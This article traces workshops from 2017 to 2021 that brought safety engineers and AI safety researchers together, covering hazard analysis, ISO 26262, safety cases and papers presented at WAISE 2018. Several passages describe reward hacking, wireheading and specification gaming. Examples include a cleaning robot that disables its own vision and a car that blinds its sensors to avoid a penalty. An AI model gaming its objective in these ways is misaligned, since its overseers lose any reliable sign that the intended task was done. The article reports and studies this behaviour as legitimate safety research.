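# Workshops between safety engineers and AI safety researchers, 2017–2021

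## What "safety" meant to engineers and to AI researchers before 2018

Between 2018 and 2021, the organizers of three academic workshop series tried to bring engineers of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and power plants, together with AI safety researchers. These researchers work on preventing AI systems, including future and more capable ones, from pursuing unintended goals or causing large-scale harm. WAISE, a workshop on "AI safety engineering", met at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. SafeAI met at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Both groups already used the word "safety", but they used different methods and had different accidents in mind.

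No attendance registers for the workshops appear to be public. Evidence of who took part comes from committee lists, programmes and proceedings, which name organisers, reviewers and speakers but not people who only came to listen.

### How safety engineers work

Safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm and then show that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. They use terms such as "harm" more narrowly than most people do. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, so a wrong medical diagnosis can be a harm but a badly compressed video is not. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which assumes that the probabilities are known. Varshney uses "epistemic uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be learned, and he defines safety as reducing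 both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the environment. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts this definition. Under it, a car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state even if the car in front never brakes.

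Reliability, as distinct from safety, is the probability that a system meets its specification, which states requirements that may differ from what people want. In *Safety*, a set of lecture slides on software engineering, Kaestner points out that redundancy can make a safe system out of unreliable parts. A reliable part can also be dangerous. For example, a stronger gas tank does more damage in an accident.

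For an automatic emergency brake, safety engineers usually start by defining the system, made up of the sensors, controller and brakes, and the roads and speeds it is for. They also write down their assumptions, for example that the sensors correctly report the speed and distance of the car ahead.

Next they look for hazards. One method, the hazard and operability study, takes the intended behaviour ("apply maximum braking") and applies a list of guide words that suggest ways to depart from it. Kaestner's slides give five examples. "None" means no braking command, "less" means too little force, and "late" means full force after a two-second delay. With "reverse" the car accelerates, and with "before" it brakes hard before it has detected a possible crash. Other methods start from a component that fails and follow the consequences forward, or start from the hazard and trace it back to combinations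 of faults. As Kaestner notes, none of these methods guarantees a complete list of hazards.

The engineers then estimate how severe and how likely each hazard is, and set requirements in proportion to the risk. For the brake, one requirement is that the car always keeps a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. From this requirement, the engineers derive a specification of which commands the controller must issue for which sensor readings. They use tests, simulation and deliberately injected faults for verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification meets the need). Finally, they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by this evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The safety case for the brake would list each hazard, the requirement that addresses it, and the results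 showing that the car meets that requirement.

The standard ISO 26262 sets out much of this procedure for road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that manufacturers must analyse hazards and set safety goals to address them. Each hazard receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and every requirement that follows from the safety goal inherits that level. The level determines how rigorous development must be. For example, among ways of handling software errors, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (continued operation with reduced function) at levels C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at D. Software development follows a "V model". Engineers refine requirements into an architecture and then into small units of code down the left side of the V, and test each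 layer against its description up the right side.

### What AI researchers meant by safety

Researchers who described their work as AI safety in 2016 started from the machine's goals. *Research Priorities* (2015), an article on robust and beneficial AI, ties intelligence to statistical and economic rationality, roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. A system can be intelligent in this sense and still pursue the wrong goal. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or value. Much of the concern was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can, because an error in its goals might be impossible to correct afterwards.

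The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was one centre of this work. Its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* offered three weeks of lectures and working groups in May and June 2016 on keeping AI beneficial in the long run. The series favoured technical questions that already looked tractable.

In the same month that the colloquium ended, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a version of the problem that required no belief in AGI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. They thought that scenarios about superintelligent agents were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to make the discussion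 speculative. Their running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, and they name five problems:

- Negative side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require and the objective did not penalise. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward for an office in which it finds no mess, it may disable its own vision.
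- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can ask people only rarely what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration. The robot should try out new ways of mopping without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Habits from an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

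Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has chosen the wrong objective function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. Oversight becomes difficult when the objective is correct but takes too many resources to evaluate often. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is correct.

A safety engineer would call the vase a hazard and write a requirement for it. Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid listing by hand everything the robot must leave alone. They granted that each system's designer could handle side effects, but thought a general remedy worth looking for because knocking over furniture is bad in so many tasks. The crudest remedy is to penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. An agent with that penalty would resist all change, including changes made by other people.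 A better penalty compares the future under the agent's behaviour with the future if it had stayed passive, so that only its own effects count. Even then, the designer has to define "passive" for a robot that is carrying a heavy box, and has to choose a description of the world, which determines whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing.

Writers on the AI side have kept this preference for new methods. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates the five problems and holds that some of general software safety engineering applies to AI but cannot by itself make AI systems safe. Dobbe, by contrast, argues that work in the line of Amodei and colleagues concentrates on the AI component's objective and model and neglects how people and institutions use it. The robot examples partly support him, since people appear in them mostly as a source of information for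 the robot, and nobody trains its operators or investigates its accidents.

### Why the two groups had reason to meet

Safety engineers using the V model relied on a full specification of what each component does, so that they could check every refinement against it. A component built with machine learning has no such specification to verify line by line. Its developers supply a training set, which is necessarily incomplete, and the training process fits a model to it. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and take seriously the possibility that there is none. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall would let developers filter out some false detections.

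The three also reviewed the 75 software techniques that ISO 26262 prescribes. Of these, 34 concern individual units of code, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a machine-learning component at all. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a trained model. Black-box methods such as boundary-value analysis carry over unchanged because they do not depend on the component's internal workings. This offers limited reassurance, since most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower ASIL levels.

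Their proposals were conservative. They advised against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and recommended using machine learning only for individual components of a conventional architecture. Several pedestrian detectors trained on different data could run in parallel, and disagreement between them would suggest a failure. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki then adapted the software part of the standard, one requirement at a time. They still described understanding of the subject as in its infancy.

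AI safety research had reached these automotive engineers by 2017. Salay and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues and give a driving example of reward hacking, in which a car penalised for driving too close to others learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it cannot "see" how close it is. They did not think this called for a new kind of safety, because the behaviour stems from a fault in the reward function and the standard already deals with faults. They did think the standard should no longer limit hazards to harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who stops paying attention because the assistance seems smarter than it is can be harmed even if nothing malfunctions.

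On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot crashed into a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the design let the driver disengage for long periods and that the control system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path, which Tesla had not designed it to do. A car can be perfectly reliable in the engineers' sense and still crash in this way if its specification does not cover crossing trucks.

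Varshney, at IBM, had come to the same gap from the machine-learning side. The usual way to train a model h is to minimise its average loss on m training examples,

R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ lies from the correct answer yᵢ. This deals with risk and leaves out epistemic uncertainty. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, or may be missing from rare regions, where the model's answer then reflects the developers' assumptions more than any data. Averages over very many cases also mean little if a hospital will use the model on a handful of patients. And L counts prediction error, which is not the same as injury.

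He then looked for machine-learning counterparts to four strategies of safety engineering. Inherently safe design, such as an airship without hydrogen, becomes a preference for models that people can interpret and for inputs with a causal link to the outcome. Safety margins become training against the worst case: the developer minimises the largest possible gap between the model's risk, R(h, θ), and the lowest risk that anyone who knew θ could reach, R₀(θ), where θ is whatever is unknown about the data. The counterpart of an electrical fuse is a classifier that declines to answer and hands the case to a person. For procedural safeguards, such as audits and posted warnings, Varshney suggested careful interface design and open code and data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) extended the treatment to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. Varshney wrote that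 machine-learning systems were components of larger sociotechnical systems that might need engineering for safety, whether they were mere tools or would soon surpass human intelligence.

### Meetings in 2016 and 2017

The closest thing to a joint meeting took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 27 and 28 June 2016. The university ran a technical workshop on the first day and, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a public one on the second. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the purpose as productive collaboration between the AI community, the people who apply AI, and the assurance community, which works to establish justified confidence that a system has a required property. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*,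 announced 17 experts from fields including safety and systems engineering. Petras (2016) also invited practising engineers through the System Safety mailing list, in *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers from both traditions. Dario Amodei spoke on the first day, as did Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with long-term AI risk. The second day had a session called "Systems and Safety Engineering", whose speakers included people from Uber and the car-parts maker ZF. Neither Amodei nor Mallah is listed as a speaker that day, so the programme is weak evidence that they and the safety engineers talked to each other.

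The government's conclusions, published in October 2016 in OSTP's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than the programme. The report reproduced the five cleaning-robot problems in full. Then, under the heading "AI Safety Engineering", it stated that AI practitioners could learn much from makers of aircraft, power plants and bridges about verification and validation, safety cases and risk management. Recommendation 19 asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The term "AI safety engineering" appeared again two years later in the name of WAISE. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) also welcomed the report, but highlighted a different recommendation, which called for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring.

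Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile begun their own workshop series, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Steinhardt's call for papers, *CfP* (2016), announced the first workshop for 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. Jacob Steinhardt was a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, and two of his five fellow organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. The topics were robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, adaptation to change, and monitoring by people. A second workshop followed in December at the NIPS conference in Barcelona. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored it and counted 29 papers "in AI safety" (CSER, 2016).

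These workshops covered some of the same subjects as safety engineering but did not recruit from it. NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* uses the phrase "reliability engineering for machine learning systems", but the fields it lists are human-robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, which describes the 2017 edition, adds reinforcement learning, game theory and cognitive science. Neither mentions hazard analysis or safety cases.

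The surviving calls and programmes for 2017 show no true joint workshop. Contact that year came through citations. Besides the ISO 26262 analysis, one example is *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), a paper in the SAFECOMP proceedings that cites Varshney's 2016 paper. It uses the structure of an assurance case to set out what one would have to argue about a learned driving function.

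Two meetings in 2018 resembled the later series. AAAI (2018) hosted a workshop on "Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems" on 3 February, which aimed to combine machine learning, software engineering, security and algorithmic game theory. It focused on whether systems meet their requirements for quality and dependability, and its listed disciplines did not include safety engineering or alignment. ICML's *DISE1* (2018), a joint workshop in Stockholm on 15 July, was about machine learning for safety-critical engineering. It opened with a paper on quality assurance for safety-critical learning systems, but much of the rest of the day covered detecting anomalies and faults in plants, networks and machines.

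### The three series and their hosts

SAFECOMP is an engineering conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems. EWICS TC7, a European committee on industrial computer systems, founded it in 1979. According to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), the 2018 conference accepted 20 of 63 submissions for a single track, and its programme committee included academics and people from Siemens, Thales, Volvo and the European Space Agency. WAISE was one of five workshops on the day before the main conference.

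AAAI and IJCAI are large general AI conferences that cover learning, planning, reasoning and language. AAAI is the annual meeting of a scientific society and is usually held in North America, while IJCAI moves between continents. From September 2020, all three series moved online because of the pandemic. For those editions, the table gives the planned location if there was one.

| Workshop | Date | Place | Host conference |
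|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | September 2018 | Västerås, Sweden | SAFECOMP 2018 |
| SafeAI 2019 | January 2019 | Honolulu, United States | AAAI-19 |
| AISafety 2019 | August 2019 | Macao, China | IJCAI-19 |
| WAISE 2019 | September 2019 | Turku, Finland | SAFECOMP 2019 |
| SafeAI 2020 | February 2020 | New York, United States | AAAI-20 |
| WAISE 2020 | September 2020 | Online (Lisbon, Portugal) | SAFECOMP 2020 |
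| AISafety 2020 | January 2021 | Online (Yokohama, Japan) | IJCAI-PRICAI 2020 |
| SafeAI 2021 | February 2021 | Online | AAAI-21 |
| AISafety 2021 | August 2021 | Online (Montreal, Canada) | IJCAI-21 |
| WAISE 2021 | September 2021 | Online (York, United Kingdom) | SAFECOMP 2021 |

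## The first WAISE workshop, at SAFECOMP 2018

WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, first met in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. It had four organisers. Huascar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Orlando Avila-García at the IT company Atos. Rob Alexander was a lecturer in high-integrity systems engineering at the University of York. Andreas Theodorou, of the University of Bath, had co-written a paper on making robots transparent to people.

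The organisers assembled a steering committee of six, three of them from AI safety research. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had argued that machines should learn what people value by observing their choices. Mark Nitzberg worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote about the dangers of AGI. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was the committee's safety engineer and also sat on SAFECOMP's programme committee. The other two members were Raja Chatila, of a robotics institute at Sorbonne University, and Nozha Boujemaa, of the DATAIA Institute and the French computing institute INRIA.

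Yampolskiy had used the phrase "AI safety engineering" before the White House report of 2016. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) cites a talk he gave in Thessaloniki in October 2011, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach". The WAISE organisers did not explain the name's origin in their call, so he may or may not be its source.

### The call for papers

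Alexander (2018) announced the workshop on 26 March to the System Safety mailing list, where Petras had invited engineers to the Pittsburgh meeting two years earlier. Faria (2018) forwarded the call to the same list ten days later because the organisers had asked programme committee members to circulate it. The call also appeared on a community site for research on cyber-physical systems (WAISE, 2018). All three surviving copies went to engineers. The organisers may also have written to AI researchers, but no comparable posting survives.

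The organisers began from the engineers' side, writing that safety engineering and the law would need revisiting once AI systems worked close to people. They worried most about cars, care robots and industrial robots that combine autonomy with statistical models nobody can easily inspect. They placed approaches to AI safety on a scale from the purely theoretical, where they put moral philosophy and ethics, to the purely practical, and wanted to combine the two, but did not mention AGI. The organisers invited people from AI, safety engineering, ethics, standardisation and certification, robotics, cyber-physical systems, safety-critical systems, and industries from cars to retail.

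AI safety research is much more visible in the list of 29 topics, which the table sorts by origin. A topic counts as AI safety research if it covers one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or concerns the goals and values a system acquires. It counts as safety engineering if it covers something engineers already did for conventional systems or applies AI to their work.

| Origin | Topics in the call |
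|---|---|
| AI safety research (8) | Negative side effects; reward hacking and training corruption; human-in-the-loop and scalable oversight; simulation for safe exploration and training; confidence, self-esteem and distributional shift; values alignment; goals alignment; loss of values and catastrophic forgetting |
| Safety engineering (10) | Safe system architectures; runtime monitoring and adaptation; safety constraints and rules; continuous verification and validation; model-based engineering; risk assessment and reduction; standards and certification; safety of human-machine interaction; AI applied to safety engineering; experience with AI in safety-critical systems |
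| Ethics, law and policy (6) | Ethically aligned design; machine-readable ethical rules; accountability and liability; weaponisation; zero-sum and the trolley problem; algorithmic bias |
| AI in general (5) | Safe machine learning and meta-learning; predictability; uncertainty; self-explanation and transparency; education and awareness |

The organisers listed all five problems that Amodei and colleagues had named, but paired most of them with something else. They presented simulation, a familiar engineering tool, as the means to safe exploration, and paired scalable oversight with the "human in the loop", a person who supervises or approves what a machine does. Other pairings are harder to follow. They joined catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new, to a "loss of values", which seems to suggest that a machine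 might forget its values in the same way. They also listed values alignment and goals alignment as separate problems without defining either.

Hazard analysis and the safety case, two of the safety engineers' central tools, do not appear by name, though risk assessment partly overlaps with them. ASSURE, a separate workshop on safety cases then in its sixth year, took place in Västerås on the same day.

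Authors could submit position papers of up to five pages, full papers of up to twelve, or proposals for talks and sessions. At least three members of the programme committee would review each paper.

### What the organisers received

Gallina, Skavhaug and colleagues edited the papers from all five SAFECOMP workshops as *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2018), volume 11094 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. They report 28 full and 21 short papers, from 73 submissions. The contents list in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018) places 17 of these 49 papers under WAISE. WAISE was therefore the largest of the five workshops by number of papers in its first year, ahead of DECSoS, on embedded and cyber-physical systems, which had 12 papers in its thirteenth year.

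The list below sorts the 17 papers by the problem in their titles or, if a title is unclear, by the session in which the organisers placed the paper. Each paper is counted once.

- Uncertainty, changing data and errors of perception: six papers. Ashmore and Hill wrote about examining training data and monitoring distributional shift. Kläs and Vollmer classified kinds of uncertainty in machine learning. Czarnecki and Salay, who had worked through ISO 26262 together, proposed a framework for uncertainty in what an automated car perceives. Two further papers, by Chen and colleagues and by Shafaei and colleagues, also dealt with uncertainty in automated driving, and Harisubramanyabalaji and colleagues tried to make image classification more robust.
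- Judging whether a system is safe enough: four papers. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched a safety argument. Schirmer and colleagues considered unmanned aircraft, and Li, Zhang and Kaloudi asked whether autonomous vehicles could receive driving licences. Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate the risk of a driving situation from the images of a front stereo camera.
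- Ethics, responsibility and explanation: three papers. Porter and colleagues wrote about gaps in moral responsibility as systems become more autonomous, Verdiesen, Dignum and Rahwan about requirements for a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons, and Winikoff and two co-authors about how software agents can explain their plans.
- Human values and the misbehaviour of advanced AI: two papers. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, wanted to check the science behind value alignment. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, treated misbehaving machines as mentally disordered.
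- Attacks on learned behaviour: one paper, by Behzadan and Munir, on defending a reinforcement-learning system against manipulation.
- Relations between AI researchers and safety engineers: one paper, by Nascimento and colleagues.

The papers match the call's engineering topics much better than its AI safety topics. Eight of the 29 topics came from AI safety research, but only two of the 17 papers did, or three with Ashmore and Hill. Distributional shift is the only one of the five concrete problems mentioned in any title; the others are side effects, scalable oversight, safe exploration and reward hacking. Uncertainty, a single topic in the call, appears in four titles, and six titles refer to automated driving or vehicles.

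Alignment researchers may have submitted few papers, or the reviewers may have rejected them. The submission figures combine all five workshops, so we can't tell from them which happened in 2018. But reviewers accepted two-thirds of submissions overall, and SAFECOMP had encouraged workshop papers on unfinished work and controversial topics, so it seems more likely that alignment researchers submitted few papers.

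Koopman opened the day with a keynote on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicle safety, and after lunch François Terrier spoke about qualifying machine-learning components for safety-critical use. Koopman and Yampolskiy are the only steering committee members who appear in the published programme, and Yampolskiy appears only as a co-author. The programme contains no evidence that Russell or Nitzberg, who were also on the committee, took part.

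The organisers ended every session with a debate panel and assigned discussants to the papers. They put both alignment papers in a late-afternoon session, "Human-Inspired Approaches to AI Safety", chaired by Theodorou. The discussant was Ilse Verdiesen, who co-wrote the paper on autonomous weapons, so the planned response to the alignment papers came from machine ethics. Safety engineers in the audience could still have asked questions, but the programme doesn't record whether they did.

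Some of the most relevant engineers were next door at the ASSURE workshop. Robin Bloomfield's keynote there on assurance cases, in room 108, overlapped with the first WAISE session, in room 109, which included Bragg and Habli's safety argument. Habli was also one of ASSURE's four chairs. A paper by Ishikawa and Matsuno on assurance arguments for uncertain machine-learning systems also went to ASSURE.

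### A safety argument for a system that keeps learning

John Bragg worked for the missile manufacturer MBDA, and Ibrahim Habli for the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases had been done. They wrote about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on its environment, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its later behaviour. An ordinary safety case rests on predictions that engineers make at the design stage, and they have to reopen the argument if those predictions stop being true. Bragg and Habli wrote that a system that keeps learning in use may make different choices tomorrow from the ones it makes today.

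Bragg and Habli used a distinction from the safety management researcher Erik Hollnagel. "Safety-I" means making sure that as few things as possible go wrong, mainly by finding possible failures in advance and constraining the system. "Safety-II" means making sure that as many things as possible go right, by giving the system the capacity to adapt to conditions nobody predicted. They thought a learning system needed Safety-II because nobody can list its future states at design time.

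They drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language for safety cases in which boxes hold claims and links show how lower claims support higher ones. It has one top claim, one strategy and four supporting claims:

- G1, the top claim: the reinforcement-learning system is acceptably safe.
- S1, the strategy: argue from the way the system reconfigures itself.
- G2: the system is in a safe configuration.
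- G3: the system can reconfigure safely. When it changes its behaviour in response to a reward or punishment, it introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
- G4: if no safe reconfiguration is possible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- G5: the system is in that fail-safe state, with less function but at least a minimum of safety.

Three further boxes give the context of G1. In them, the engineers must define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. The environment includes the users and everyone else with a stake in the system.

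The structure resembles a proof by induction. G2 provides a safe starting point, G3 keeps the system safe through each change, and G4 and G5 provide a fallback when a change cannot be made safe. G4 is easy to overlook because stopping seems safe by definition. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that should hand control back to its driver. At high speed, the handover may be more dangerous than letting the system keep driving, so the system may have to wait until the speed and conditions are within certain limits.

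They then linked the claims to seven areas of difficulty. Several of these concern how tightly to constrain the learning, which bears on G2 and G3. If engineers analyse the limits on learning before deployment, they may be able to rule out some dangerous behaviour. But a system may have to do something wrong to learn what is safe, as a child learns from touching a hot surface. If the limits prevent that, the system would be restricted to its designers' idea of safety, which could be too pessimistic. Simulation would let it make mistakes without hurting anyone, but the simulated world differs from the real one.

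G3 and G4 also depend on detecting problems in time. Bragg and Habli adopted Leveson's idea of leading indicators, which are warning signs that a system is drifting towards unacceptable risk before an accident happens. Choosing these indicators requires some understanding of how the system makes decisions, and they doubted that people would always have it. Their example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose developers could not explain many of its moves. They raised the possibility of a system that monitors itself and writes its own safety case as it learns, but called the idea highly contentious.

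Bragg and Habli drew on AI safety research in their argument. For the context boxes, they used Russell's principles for safer AI, under which a robot should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. They asked whose values the designers should pick, since people disagree about how to trade safety against privacy or liberty. They also cited Yampolskiy's view that machines should be inherently safe and law-abiding, and wondered whether machine ethics was a "red herring". They cited Amodei and colleagues twice, on choosing a suitable mechanism of cost and reward and on the drawbacks of forbidding mistakes.

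These borrowings help frame the problem but do not change the argument. Reward hacking, for example, would directly threaten G3, because an agent that hacks its reward has reconfigured itself exactly as its learning rule directs, and the new behaviour may be hazardous. It would also threaten G4. Bragg and Habli expected the system itself to recognise when it could no longer operate safely, and the cleaning robot that disables its own vision would do this poorly. They cited the relevant paper but did not list reward hacking among their seven difficulties.

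Much of the safety case is also unfinished, so an engineer could use it to see which claims need support but not yet to approve a system. Bragg and Habli marked G2 as undeveloped and suggested that verification and validation, some of it at run time, would support it. They put the evidence for G3, G4 and G5 outside the scope of their paper. They did not apply the argument to a particular system or set a threshold for acceptable risk, and they ended with questions about how far to constrain learning and how far to let a system update its own safety case.

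### The "mindsets" paper

Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight co-authors wrote about the division between the two fields in "Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets Impacting Autonomous Vehicles Safety", which is six pages long according to dblp. Ericsson's research centre in Brazil supported the work. They defined a mindset as a set of assumptions, methods or notations so well established in a group that its members have a strong incentive to keep to their earlier choices and tools. They took this definition from Leveson's work on safety cases, in which she worried about safety engineers' own habits.

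They did a preliminary, exploratory literature review and presented the result as a viewpoint. They reported an important misalignment between AI researchers and safety researchers about how AI affects the risks of autonomous vehicles. Several fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles had recently been in the news, and they were concerned about the consequences of this misalignment. They suggested research topics that might bring the two mindsets closer.

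Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues followed it with a larger study, *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which describes the disagreement more fully. Many AI researchers and car manufacturers expect AI to make driving safer, because automation would remove accidents that human drivers cause. Other researchers, mainly in system safety, think that AI could put the safety of automated vehicles at risk.

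The two positions are compatible as far as the evidence goes. A car that never drives drunk could prevent many crashes and still cause new ones, for example by failing to recognise a truck across the road. The first group compares the machine with a human driver, while the second asks whether anyone can show that the machine's own hazards are under control, and a fleet could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

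An exploratory review can establish that both views exist in print, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are, because what the reviewers find depends on where they look. A systematic review reduces that problem by fixing its search terms and inclusion rules in advance. Several of the AI papers that Nascimento and his co-authors cited in 2018 are about recognising road signs, turn signals, traffic lights or junctions. Someone who reports a better traffic-light detector has little reason to include a hazard analysis in the same paper, so its absence reveals little about what the researcher believes, and a better search would not change that. Interviews or a survey would study a mindset more directly.

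The "AI" side of their comparison also differs from the AI side of WAISE's steering committee. Their 28 references include Koopman, Leveson and three items from the US National Transportation Safety Board, but not Russell, Yampolskiy or Amodei and colleagues. They were worried about the mindset of people building perception and driving systems. Alignment researchers would have agreed with the safety engineers that such systems could be dangerous. The misalignment that Nascimento and his co-authors reported is therefore a reason for safety engineers to talk to AI developers, but it does not show how far safety engineers and AI safety researchers disagreed.

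### Two papers from the alignment side

Behzadan and colleagues use the term "safety engineering" in their paper's title. They claim that AI systems are becoming so complex that formal analysis, for example of which states a system can reach, will soon be of limited use, and that AGI will make the problem worse. Psychiatrists similarly cannot derive a patient's behaviour from the state of each neuron, so they work with symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. The paper proposes the same approach for AI systems.

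They compare an agent that tampers with its own reward, which AI safety researchers call wireheading, to an addict. They also suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent that meets extremely negative rewards while exploring might develop something like depression or post-traumatic stress. They then propose three lines of research. Modelling would put these parallels in mathematical form and test them in simulation. Diagnosis would use statistical deviations in behaviour, or traps set to catch misconduct, and compare the results with a catalogue of machine disorders like the manual that American psychiatrists use. Treatment would either retrain the agent in a controlled environment, which they call "correctional training", or manipulate its reward signals from outside, as an equivalent of medication.

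They ran no experiments and argue mostly by analogy. They count any behaviour that harms the agent, its environment or society as a disorder. This makes value misalignment a disorder by definition, without showing that it shares causes or cures with any psychiatric condition. The approach would become useful if, for example, agents with addiction-like behaviour turned out to respond to the same kind of retraining. Their paper calls for that sort of experiment.

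A safety engineer would find familiar tasks in the paper by Behzadan and colleagues, such as detecting abnormal behaviour while a system runs and correcting it. But none of its 17 references is a work of safety engineering, and it contains no hazard analysis or safety case. The authors use "verification and validation" to mean checking their models of disorders. They say it is not always feasible to shut down or reset a disordered agent, and that treatment may then be preferable because it keeps the agent's useful skills. For Bragg and Habli, the fail-safe state exists for this situation, and two of their four supporting claims would have no basis in a system without one. Behzadan and colleagues do not say what should keep people safe during the treatment, which engineers would ask early.

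The paper by Sarma and colleagues has even less to do with safety engineering, and it was not written for the workshop. They had released it in December 2017, three months before the call. They expected future AI systems to infer human values from behaviour. A system that began with a good rough model of those values would need fewer examples and might do less damage while it learned. Neuropsychology could supply that model, but many published findings in psychology and neighbouring fields had failed to replicate. Sarma and colleagues therefore proposed to identify the "linchpin" results about human values, which much other work depends on, and repeat those studies. One candidate was the dispute over whether emotions are inherited programs or mostly products of social learning.

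They wanted to reassure readers who were sceptical of long-term concerns. They saw present-day AI safety and the safety of superintelligent systems as parts of one continuum, and thought people could work on either without tension. They gave medical systems whose treatment plans doctors cannot interpret as an example of a nearer problem. They cited Amodei and colleagues, and Theodorou's paper on robot transparency, but no work on hazards, standards or assurance. They demanded that researchers check the evidence before building on it, which is close to what an assessor asks of a safety case, although they did not draw the comparison.

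Sarma and colleagues discussed Russell's three principles, as did Bragg and Habli. Sarma and colleagues accepted the aim of learning human values and asked whether the science was good enough to do it. Bragg and Habli doubted that designers could settle on one set of values, a question they needed to answer before they could define "acceptably safe". Neither paper cites the other, and the organisers scheduled them more than five hours apart.

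## Safety engineers debate the term "AI safety", November 2018

Seven weeks after WAISE met in Västerås, subscribers to the System Safety mailing list argued over whether "AI safety" had anything to do with safety. The list is public, and the WAISE call had appeared on it twice that spring. The thread ran from 9 to 13 November 2018 and has at least fifteen messages from nine people, two of whom wrote only about e-mail filters. It can't stand in for a survey of the profession, and it was small even for this list. *October 2018 Archives by date* (2018) records 153 messages for the month before. But the participants were mostly engineers writing to other engineers, and they disagreed openly.

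### The link that started the thread

Robert Schaefer, a research engineer at MIT, opened the thread on a Friday evening with *AI and safety* (Schaefer, 2018). He posted three links to the work of Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind: her website, a post she had published on 1 November, and a database of learning systems that made undesirable choices when given a specification.

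Krakovna had introduced the database that April. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she explained that she had merged several scattered lists, and she asked readers to send in more cases of behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

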